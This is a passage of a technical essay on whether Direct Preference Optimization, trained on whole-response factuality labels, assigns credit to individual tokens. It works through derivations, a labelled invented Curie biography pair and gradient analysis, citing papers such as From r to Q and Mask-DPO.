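# Whether response-level DPO already assigns credit to individual tokens

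## DPO, mixed responses and the question of credit

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single classification loss.

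The label in a preference pair covers a whole response, but a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some tokens in a response may have contributed to its label while others counted against it. Working out which parts caused the rating is called credit assignment. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that a model trained with DPO learns to do some of this for individual tokens, even though only whole responses are labelled. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mask-DPO* that response-level labels inevitably encourage false sentences in the chosen response and penalise true ones in the rejected response, so they remove both from the loss.

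Factual accuracy is useful for comparing the two positions because a fact-checker can assess each claim in a response and see which parts deserved the label.

### Responses that are partly true

Long answers from language models tend to mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures this by breaking a response into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and reporting the share that a reference source supports. The paper tested biographies against Wikipedia, since biographies consist mostly of specific statements that leave little room for debate. ChatGPT's biographies at the time averaged about 35 atomic facts and scored 58%, and 40% of their sentences combined supported and unsupported facts.

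Models have improved a great deal since, but they still give mixed answers to hard questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on questions about law, medicine, research and coding. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. Outside coding, a claim counted as hallucinated if its cited source did not exist or did not support it, which is a stricter test than whether the claim is false. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family had already reduced the rate to around 1% on easier long-form questions.

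### How a factuality pair comes about

Human checking is slow and expensive, so the people who build factuality pairs automate it. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method. The researchers sampled ten short biographies of each person from the model. GPT-3.5 split each biography into atomic claims, and a smaller model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, compared every claim with Wikipedia. A biography's truthfulness score was the fraction of its claims that passed. For any two biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the chosen response and the other the rejected one. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, minus any ties.

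Another version needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a language model answered the question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed with the most common one served as an estimate of the probability that the claim was true.

Later recipes mostly keep only the best and worst responses. Gu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question, had a trained annotator model judge every sentence, and paired the response with the highest share of hallucination-free sentences with the one with the lowest. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) took the pair with the widest accuracy gap out of ten samples, provided that the gap exceeded ten percentage points and the two lengths were within about 10% of each other. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they contain fewer false statements, so without the length condition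 DPO would teach the model to write less.

Trying to avoid mixed responses by writing better chosen ones can make the trained model less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried something close to this with Llama-2 7B, a small open model. They used biographies the model wrote with access to retrieved documents as chosen responses, and its unaided biographies as rejected ones. The retrieval-assisted biographies were more accurate (a FActScore of 55.4% against 39.1%), but the model trained on these pairs scored only 23.5%. When both responses came from the unaided model and FActScore decided which was chosen, the trained model scored 41.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to the assisted biographies containing information the model did not have, which encouraged it to assert things it did not know.

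If both responses have to come from the model itself, the chosen response is only the best of several imperfect attempts and will usually contain some of the model's errors. The checker has already found those errors. Each of these recipes produces a verdict on every claim or sentence, averages the verdicts into one score per response, and compares two scores to decide which response won. Ordinary DPO training uses only the result of that comparison.

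### Two biographies

The following pair, invented for illustration, has the features that matter. Both responses answer a request for a short biography of Marie Curie.

| Response | Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | True |
| Chosen | She moved to London in 1891 to study physics. | False |
| Chosen | She discovered polonium and radium with her husband, Pierre. | True |
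| Chosen | She was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. | True |
| Rejected | Marie Curie was born in Vienna in 1867. | False |
| Rejected | She trained as a surgeon. | False |
| Rejected | She discovered uranium. | False |
| Rejected | Her daughter Irène shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | True |

In the chosen biography, 75% of the sentences are true, compared with 25% in the rejected one, so the label is right overall. But it is wrong for two sentences, the false one about London in the chosen response and the true one about Irène in the rejected response. Only one word of the London sentence is wrong, because Curie did move in 1891 to study physics, but to Paris.

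### From a preference to a loss

To turn such a pair into a training signal, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to relate comparisons to underlying scores. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the winner and the loser). The probability that a comparison comes out in favour of $y_w$ is then

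$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between the two rewards counts.

RLHF looks for a model that earns high reward without straying far from where it started. The starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. A positive constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. For any given reward, the model that strikes the best balance has a known form:

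$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of reach in practice. The step that makes DPO work is to solve this equation for the reward:

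$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the term drops out of the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, ask it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

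$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of a response, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Anyone with both models can compute it from their probabilities, without a separate network.

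Before training, the two models are identical, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen biography by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The implicit rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, the gap is 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. But the loss would be the same if training had lowered the log-probability of the chosen biography by 5 and that of the rejected one by 15. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes a falling likelihood of the chosen response as a known side effect of DPO, particularly when the two responses differ in only a few tokens.

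### What the label leaves open

Gu and colleagues start their objection from the chosen response's log-ratio, a sum with one term for each sentence. Pushing this sum up pushes up the term for London along with the terms for Warsaw, radium and the Nobel Prize. Pushing down the rejected response's sum also pushes down the sentence about Irène, which the model should keep.

This is hard to dispute for a single pair. But training uses thousands of pairs, and a false statement should turn up more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones, so the pushes on it may partly cancel or even be negative overall. How much they cancel depends on how the training pairs are selected. When every pair of samples goes into the training set, as with Tian and colleagues, a biography ranked fifth out of ten is the chosen response in five pairs and the rejected response in four, so its errors get pushed both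 ways. A recipe that keeps only the best and worst samples uses each once. Any correction to the London sentence then has to come from other prompts, through whatever the model shares between them. I don't expect the argument to be settled at this level of generality, partly because "DPO assigns credit to tokens" can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "DPO assigns credit to tokens"

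*Decomposition* is the weakest of them. It means that the implicit reward of a response can be written as a sum with one term per token. Each term, called a token score, is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for that token to the reference model's, given the text before it. Recent methods use this split routinely. For example, *TLRS-DPO* (2026) computes the scores and treats high ones in a rejected response as a typical sign of excessive confidence in poor text. The split follows from the way language models assign probability to text, so it exists for any trained model and any reference model, even if the trained model learned from random labels. Rafailov and colleagues give the terms a deeper interpretation in their 2024 derivation, but they also observe that any language model is optimal for *some* reward on tokens, and that this reward may not be well-behaved.

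*Separation* is the claim that DPO training raises the probability of good tokens and lowers that of bad ones, even within one response. In the example, "Warsaw" would become more probable and "London" less probable, although both appear in the chosen biography.

*Localisation* means that the finished model's token scores show where the errors are. In the chosen biography, for example, the scores would dip at "London". This meaning has the most practical value, because the scores could then be used to find errors in text that no training pair contained, without a separate detector.

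Decomposition can hold while separation and localisation both fail. Suppose the chosen biography has 40 tokens and training raises the log-probability of each by 0.125. The total gain is 5 and the implicit reward is still 0.5. The sum over tokens is valid, but "London" has gained as much as "Warsaw". The loss on this pair would be the same if the whole gain had fallen on "Warsaw", because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' totals.

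Separation and localisation can also occur without each other. A model that starts as a copy of the reference model has token scores of zero everywhere, so a token's later score measures how much training has changed its probability. Separation depends on the sign of that change, and localisation depends on how it compares with the changes in neighbouring tokens. If every token in the chosen biography rose and "London" rose least, the scores would locate the error even though training had made it more probable. Conversely, training might lower false tokens slightly on average across a dataset, while the scores in any one biography remained too noisy to locate its error.

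Writers on the subject do not always distinguish equal weights from equal scores. *Se-DPO* (2026) objects that DPO adds up the token log-ratios with equal weight and so implicitly treats all tokens as equally important. The formula does weight them equally, but the log-ratios themselves can differ, and the same paper finds that these scores vary in size and shift considerably during training. In an example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave nearly uniform scores across a pair of responses, but somewhat lower ones to several wrong tokens in the rejected response. That example could be cited as evidence either for or against localisation.

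## How the reward of a response divides into token scores

The implicit reward of any response splits into token scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that, once DPO has reached its optimum, a token's score is the reward for that token plus the change it makes to the reward still to come. A token can therefore score low even if it adds no factual error.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

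The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one choice among all possible responses. The reward model in classical RLHF also scores only complete responses, but the reinforcement learning algorithm that then trains the language model estimates future reward at every token. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to remove this mismatch by deriving DPO token by token.

They describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard framework in reinforcement learning for choices that follow one another. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Each token may earn a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the Bradley-Terry model compares the totals:

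$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^w,a_t^w) - \sum_t r(s_t^l,a_t^l)\Big).$$

If a labeller cares only about the finished text, every token gets zero reward except the last, which marks the end of the response. The derivation also covers a labeller who counts true claims, in which case the reward is split across several tokens. As before, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

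### Value, Q-function and advantage

The value $V(s)$ of a partial text is the future reward that the best possible model can expect from it, after paying that price. A finished text has no future, so its value is zero. The values of shorter texts follow by working backwards from the ends. If $s'$ is the text $s$ with the token $a$ added, then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

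The formula for $Q$ is a form of the Bellman equation: a token is worth what it earns now plus the value of the text it leads to. The formula for $V$ averages this worth over the possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. It is a "soft" average, which leans towards the best tokens because the optimal model will choose those more often. That model is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta},$$

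which has the same shape as the solution for whole responses, with $V(s)$ doing the job of the normalising constant. (Rafailov and colleagues include $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ in $Q$. In their version the model's logits, the raw numbers from which it computes next-token probabilities, play the part of $Q$. The token scores come out the same.)

Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation gives the central result:

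$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The left side is the token score. The difference between $Q$ and $V$ is the token's advantage, or how much better the token is than expected from the preceding text.

In the sum over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values all cancel (the sum telescopes). This leaves the total reward minus $V(s_0)$, the value of the bare prompt. $V(s_0)$ equals the $\beta \log Z(x)$ of the response-level derivation and drops out of the comparison in the same way, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues have reinterpreted the existing method without changing it, so if their account is right, every DPO run has been learning token-level advantages, more or less accurately.

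### Why "token-level reward" is misleading

Papers often call these scores token-level rewards. *Se-DPO* describes DPO as implicitly learning such a reward, and *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase for the terms of the split log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues also use it. The phrase is harmless if "reward" means any set of numbers that leads to the same preferences. But readers may take it to mean how much the labeller valued each token, which can be quite different from the scores.

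The running sum of the scores through token $t$ equals the rewards so far plus $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_0)$, because the intermediate values cancel. When the whole reward comes at the end, the running sum is therefore the current value minus the starting value. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a value. Running sums should be used to compare how promising two half-written answers to the same prompt are, and individual scores to find where an answer went wrong.

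The same confusion affects process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work in which some researchers define a step's reward as whether the step is correct, and others as the expected outcome after it. The paper itself uses the change in expected outcome, which is the step's advantage. A correct step can have a low expected outcome after it if the problem is hard, and it can lower the expected outcome if it leads to a dead end.

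Rafailov and colleagues also used the cancellation to connect DPO with search. Some systems search for good text by adding each unfinished candidate's rewards to its estimated value. For an optimal DPO model, this is equivalent to searching for the most probable text. They tested this search with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. Keeping five candidates at each step instead of one raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. This is only weak evidence about individual tokens, because the search depends on each candidate's total.

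### A worked example with two tokens

A minimal example has two tokens, a first token and an ending, with $\beta = 1$. A true ending has a reward of 2, a false ending has a reward of 0, and the first token has a reward of 0. The reference model chooses A or B as the first token with equal probability. It then writes a true ending with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B. For instance, A might open a sentence about Curie's birthplace, which the model usually gets right, and B a sentence about her first teaching post, which it usually gets wrong, though neither opening states anything false.

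The formula for the value gives

$$V(\text{A}) = \log(0.9\,e^2 + 0.1) \approx 1.91, \qquad V(\text{B}) = \log(0.2\,e^2 + 0.8) \approx 0.82,$$

and the value at the start is $\log(0.5\,e^{1.91} + 0.5\,e^{0.82}) \approx 1.51$. Subtracting each value from the next, and adding any reward, gives the token scores.

| Response | Reward | Score of first token | Score of ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
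| A, true ending | 2 | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.49 |
| A, false ending | 0 | +0.40 | −1.91 | −1.51 |
| B, true ending | 2 | −0.68 | +1.18 | +0.49 |
| B, false ending | 0 | −0.68 | −0.82 | −1.51 |

The totals are the rewards minus 1.51, up to rounding, so the two false responses are equally bad. But their token scores are very different. After A, the false ending takes more than the whole penalty. After B, the first token takes about 45% of the penalty because it raises a subject on which the reference model is unreliable. A reader using the scores to look for errors would immediately find the false ending after A, but after B would find two tokens with similar scores, only one of which states anything false.

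True endings also get different scores. A true ending scores only 0.09 after A, because the reference model was already very likely to produce one there, but 1.18 after B. A high score marks a token that turned out better than expected, so a routine true statement may score close to zero.

A score of zero doesn't separate good tokens from bad ones either. Rafailov and colleagues show that when the reference model writes the next token, the average score is negative wherever the two models differ. In the example, the first token scores −0.14 on average, although neither A nor B is an error. Rafailov and colleagues use the same argument to explain why the chosen responses can become less probable during DPO if the developers had already fine-tuned the reference model on them.

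How the penalty is divided depends on $\beta$. Yuan and colleagues prove that the soft average always lies between the plain average and the best possible outcome, approaching the plain average as $\beta$ grows and the best outcome as $\beta$ shrinks. With a very large $\beta$, B would receive 0.7 out of a total penalty of 1.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, B would receive only about 0.10 out of 1.94, because a true ending is still possible after B and the optimal model would nearly always write it. The smaller $\beta$ therefore seems to localise the penalty better, but training would have to make the false ending after B about 100 million times less probable to reach this division, and a run that stops earlier may divide the penalty differently.

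### Reward shaping and Theorem 1

The labeller in the example paid nothing for the first token, but the trained model gives it a score of +0.40 or −0.68. Both sets of numbers lead to the same behaviour because they differ only by what reinforcement learning researchers call potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every partial text and zero to every finished one, and replace the reward by

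$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

A token that leads to a text with a high $\Phi$ gets a higher score, and the scores of later tokens fall by the same total amount. Over a complete response, the changes add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for both responses in a pair. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping never changes which policy is optimal. It also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

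A token score is the original reward after shaping, with $V$ as the potential. Two rewards are equivalent if shaping turns one into the other. By Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues, for any reference model and any positive $\beta$, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. This reward gives the same preference probabilities as the original, and $\pi$ is the optimal model for the whole class. DPO therefore loses no generality by representing rewards as log-ratios, even when the original reward scores every token separately.

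The theorem also limits what comparisons can reveal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even infinitely many comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to shaping, and leave it undetermined in situations that never arise. The proof uses discounted rewards, which are unusual for language models, but the cancellation above has the same effect in text, so labels on whole responses cannot show whether the labeller rewarded B or only the ending.

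Credit can still be learned from response-level labels, because the token scores are the same for every reward in the class. Suppose two models both fit the preferences between all possible responses perfectly. Their implicit rewards for a given prompt can then differ only by a constant, so one model's probabilities are a fixed multiple of the other's. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the multiple is one, and the two models agree on every token. Perfect comparisons of whole responses thus determine the advantage of every token, but not its reward.

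Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons between fragments of a trajectory would also determine the reward. A fact-checker's verdicts on separate claims provide similar information. But the optimal model is the same for every reward in the class, so if the comparisons of whole responses were perfect and complete, these verdicts would not change the final model. Using them in training can help only if the comparisons are incomplete, the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, or training falls short of the optimum.

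### An identity that holds for every model

Yuan and colleagues extend the token-level account beyond DPO. Write $\hat r_\theta(y)$ for the implicit reward of a complete response and $q_t$ for the sum of its token scores up to and including token $t$. Their Proposition 3.1 is

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta} \,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\Big].$$

The running sum up to token $t$ equals the soft average of the implicit rewards of all the complete responses the reference model could produce by continuing the text from there.

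The proof uses the fact that the exponential of $\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta$ is the trained model's probability of the complete response divided by the reference model's. When this ratio is averaged over the reference model's continuations of the first $t$ tokens, the factor for those tokens is fixed and comes out of the average. For the remaining factor, weighting by the reference model's probability cancels the denominator and leaves the trained model's probability of the continuation. These probabilities sum to one over all continuations, so the average equals the fixed factor, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

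In the example, the two complete responses that begin with A have implicit rewards of 0.49 and −1.51. After A, the reference model produces them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The soft average of the two rewards is 0.40, which equals the score of A.

The proof does not depend on how the model was trained. Yuan and colleagues apply it to DPO, to NCA, another loss that they train on pairs, and to KTO and a cross-entropy loss, which can learn from single responses marked right or wrong. They present their result as containing that of Rafailov and colleagues. It is indeed a more general property, but it is less informative about credit, because the expectation is over the model's own implicit reward and the identity would hold exactly even if that reward were nonsense.

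If a model is trained to optimality on reversed labels, so that false endings get a reward of 2 and true ones 0, the same calculation gives A a score of −0.86 and B a score of +0.46. The running sum is still a proper value and each score is still a proper advantage, but for a reward that favours false endings. When Yuan and colleagues use the identity to score the steps of mathematics solutions, the quality of the scores therefore depends entirely on what the model learned from its outcome labels.

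Rafailov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by running the Bellman equation in reverse. Each token makes the text longer, so generation never returns to an earlier state. One can therefore work backwards from the finished texts and find exactly one reward for which a given $Q$-function is optimal. Adding a constant to all the logits at one point changes $Q$ and this reward, but not the model's behaviour, and the new reward is a shaped version of the old one. This reasoning underlies their observation that any language model is optimal for some reward. They add that how close the learned advantages come to the true ones depends on the training data. Their highlighted summary, in which the wrong tokens stand out, illustrates what can happen when the data are good enough.

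### When the reward adds up over claims

The derivation is more informative if the reward has some structure. Suppose that each true claim earns 1 and each false claim 0, that every response contains four claims, and that the truth of one claim does not affect the reference model's chance of getting the next one right. Let $\beta$ be 1 again, and let the reference model get each claim right half the time. The soft average reward of a claim is then $\log(0.5e + 0.5) \approx 0.62$. The value after a claim is the same whether the claim is true or false, so only the claim's own reward affects its score. A true claim scores $1 - 0.62 = +0.38$ and a false one scores −0.62, wherever they appear in the response.

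If each sentence in the pair of Curie biographies counts as one claim, the chosen biography has three true claims and one false one, which total +0.52. The rejected biography has one true claim and three false ones, which total −1.48. The gap of 2 equals the difference in the number of true claims. The true sentence about Irène scores +0.38 even though it is in the rejected biography, and the false sentence about London scores −0.62 even though it is in the chosen one. A perfectly fitted model would write the true version of each claim with probability 0.73, up from 0.5.

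This is the best theoretical reply to Gu and colleagues. They are right that the loss on this pair lowers the probability of the Irène sentence. But across all possible pairs, responses with this true claim are preferred more often than otherwise identical responses with a false one. The updates that raise and lower the true claim's probability balance only at the optimum, where its probability has risen.

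The score also tends to go to the right words. Suppose the labeller rewards the claim about Curie's move only when the sentence ends, and the reference model is equally likely to write "Paris" or "London". After "London", nothing later in the sentence can make the claim true, so the value drops immediately. "London" gets the whole −0.62 and the words after it score zero. The same mechanism put part of the blame on B in the earlier example. It moves blame to the earlier point where the outcome becomes predictable, which may be the factual error or a choice of subject before it that isn't itself wrong.

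Real factuality data depart from these assumptions. One false claim often leads to others. If a biography places Curie in London, the next sentence may describe her professors there, and the score of "London" will then include some of the penalty for errors the model has not yet made. The recipes of Tian and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues also compare the *share* of true statements rather than their number. A claim's weight then depends on how many other claims the response contains, so the rewards of individual claims no longer add up.

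The recipes also always choose the response with the higher score, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes a labeller who sometimes picks the worse one, more often when the scores are close. Skalse and colleagues point out that the frequency of these mistakes reveals how far apart two rewards are, while error-free comparisons reveal only their order. With error-free labels, a response must still outscore a copy of itself with an added false claim, but the labels don't determine by how much, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening every gap.

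### How many comparisons the scores need

All of this assumes that the model fits the preferences between every pair of possible responses. With fewer comparisons, a model can match the labels perfectly and still assign credit badly. In the example of A and B, suppose the training data only compare A with a true ending to B with a false one. The labels favour the first response 88% of the time, as a reward gap of 2 implies. A model can reproduce this by raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88 and leaving the probabilities of the endings unchanged. A then scores +0.57, B scores −1.43, and both endings score zero. This model has learned to avoid the subject of B, but when it does write B, it still goes on to a false ending 80% of the time.

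Gao and colleagues call the credit given to any one token "weakly identified" because training constrains only the sum, and many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit equally well. In the example, more comparisons would solve this problem. If the data also compare A with a true ending to A with a false one, the shared first token cancels, and the whole difference in reward must come from the endings. A similar pair that starts with B does the same for the other two endings. The three comparisons link all four responses and leave only one solution, provided each is repeated often enough to measure its win rate.

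This does not scale to real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{188}$ sequences of 40 tokens, and any realistic training set contains almost none of them. Everything else depends on how the model generalises from its training pairs, which the derivation does not address.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, examine what happens when the reference model does not cover all possible responses. They consider it unrealistic to expect the log-ratio to match the true reward on every response. At best, they argue, the average error will be small over responses like those in the data. They then show that this may not be enough, using an example with three possible responses, of which the reference model produces only two. A DPO model can get the implicit rewards of those two almost right but slightly too low, and the leftover probability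 goes to the third response, for which it has no data.

Song and colleagues also prove a positive result. If no model under consideration can make a response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference model does, then the DPO model falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C$ times the square root of the average squared error. For long responses, $C$ can be enormous. If a biography has 40 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about one in a trillion. A model that always wrote that biography would make it about a trillion times more probable, so $C$ would have to be at least that large, and the bound would be useless in practice. The bound also covers only the overall quality of the model's responses, so a model could come close to the optimum while still misjudging tokens in the rare responses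 where its errors occur.

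## What one training step does to each token

In practice, whether credit reaches the right tokens depends on how each training step affects individual tokens and how those effects carry over to other texts.

### One multiplier for the whole pair

Write $\Delta$ for the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. The reference model stays fixed, so only the trained model's log-probabilities depend on the parameters $\theta$. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

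$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big].$$

Every token in the chosen response has the multiplier $+\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, and every token in the rejected response has its negative, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier's size starts at 0.05, because both implicit rewards are zero. It falls to about 0.027 when $\Delta$ reaches 1, and rises to about 0.073 when $\Delta$ is $-1$, where the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that a version of the method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

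In the two Curie biographies, every token in the false sentence about London therefore starts with a multiplier of +0.05, and every token in the true sentence about Irène starts with −0.05. This is exactly what Gu and colleagues object to. The multiplier shrinks as the gap widens, whichever tokens account for the gap. If "Warsaw" alone widens it, the upward push on "London" shrinks too, but nothing in this pair reverses the increase "London" has already received.

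Because training reinforces whatever the chosen response contains, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, accept a response as chosen only if a classifier judges it free of hallucination. They work with models that answer questions about images, and they drop any prompt whose samples all hallucinate or are all clean. Their method halved the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, on one benchmark, although it also included repeated rounds of sampling and a reweighting of pairs. Far fewer long biographies would pass such a filter. At the 58% accuracy that Min and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, with 35 facts per biography and independent errors, only about one biography in 190 million would be free of errors.

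### Why equal multipliers give unequal updates

Each token's update is the multiplier times the gradient of the token's log-probability, which depends on the probability the model already gave that token. The gradient is 1 minus the token's probability for its own logit, and the negative of the other token's probability for each other logit at that position. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore has a gradient of 0.01 on its own logit, and one with a probability of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.5.

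If the step acted directly on the logits, the gain in log-probability would be proportional to the squared length of this gradient. With only one alternative token in each case, the squared length is 0.0002 for the near-certain token and 0.5 for the uncertain one, which is 2,500 times as large. In the London sentence, the model may be almost certain of "to" after "She moved" and quite unsure of the city, so the city's name would get most of the update. DPO therefore concentrates its updates on words that carry facts, but whether it raises or lowers their probability still depends on the label of the whole response, and that label is wrong for "London".

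DPO pushes down improbable tokens in the rejected response at almost full strength. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises Ren and Sutherland's finding that these downward pushes dominate DPO's gradient and concentrate probability on whichever token was already the most likely at each position. This helps if the most likely token is correct, but does harm if it expresses a common misconception.

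Both Curie biographies begin "Marie Curie was born in". Since these shared tokens follow identical text, their upward and downward gradients cancel exactly. At the next word, the terms for the model's existing probabilities also cancel, leaving +1 on the logit of "Warsaw" and −1 on that of "Vienna", so in this example the response-level label assigns credit to exactly the right words.

The exact cancellation ends there because, although both sentences continue with "in 1867", the phrase follows "Warsaw" in one and "Vienna" in the other. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two responses that differ in a single token. In the chosen response, the probability of the shared text before the difference stays the same, the probability of the differing token rises, and the probability of the shared text after it falls. The proof assumes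 that the later words are at least as probable in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and that the two sets of predictions change together because one network makes both.

Suppose the model gives "1867" a probability of 0.9 after "Warsaw" and 0.8 after "Vienna". The upward push on its logit after "Warsaw" is 0.1, and the downward push after "Vienna" is 0.2. If both act on the same parameters, the net effect is −0.1, and the correct year becomes less probable even though both responses contain it.

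Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this on a very small model, GPT-2 small, with pairs about the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more probable. When both responses continued with the same words, the chosen one became less probable, and the drop was larger when those words were "sentiment based on my judgement" than when they were just "sentiment". The gradients of "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of the matching words were strongly aligned.

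Two biographies sampled separately rarely share the same wording for long, so most of the false claims in a chosen response have no true counterpart at the same point in the rejected one. Any correction of those claims has to come from other pairs.

### Credit by averaging over many pairs

A simple model shows how this could work. Two responses contain $N$ claims each, every claim is true with probability one half, independently of the others, and the response with more true claims becomes the chosen one. Ties drop out. Now take one true claim. Its response wins with probability exactly one half, ties with probability $q = \binom{2N}{N}/4^N$, and loses the rest of the time. Without the ties, the share of true claims that land in the chosen response is

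$$\frac{1}{2(1-q)}.$$

By symmetry, the same share of false claims is in the rejected response. The last column of the table shows roughly how many times a claim must appear before its average push is two standard errors from zero, if each appearance is in a separate pair and all pushes are the same size.

| Claims per response | Chance of a tie | True claims in the chosen response | Appearances needed |
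|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 69% | 24 |
| 20 | 13% | 57% | 190 |
| 100 | 6% | 53% | 1,100 |

When each response contains four claims, a true claim gets 69 upward pushes for every 31 downward ones, so the errors in the labels mostly cancel out. With 20 claims, it gets 57 upward pushes for every 43 downward ones, because each claim has less influence on which response wins. Labeling each claim directly would give the right sign every time.

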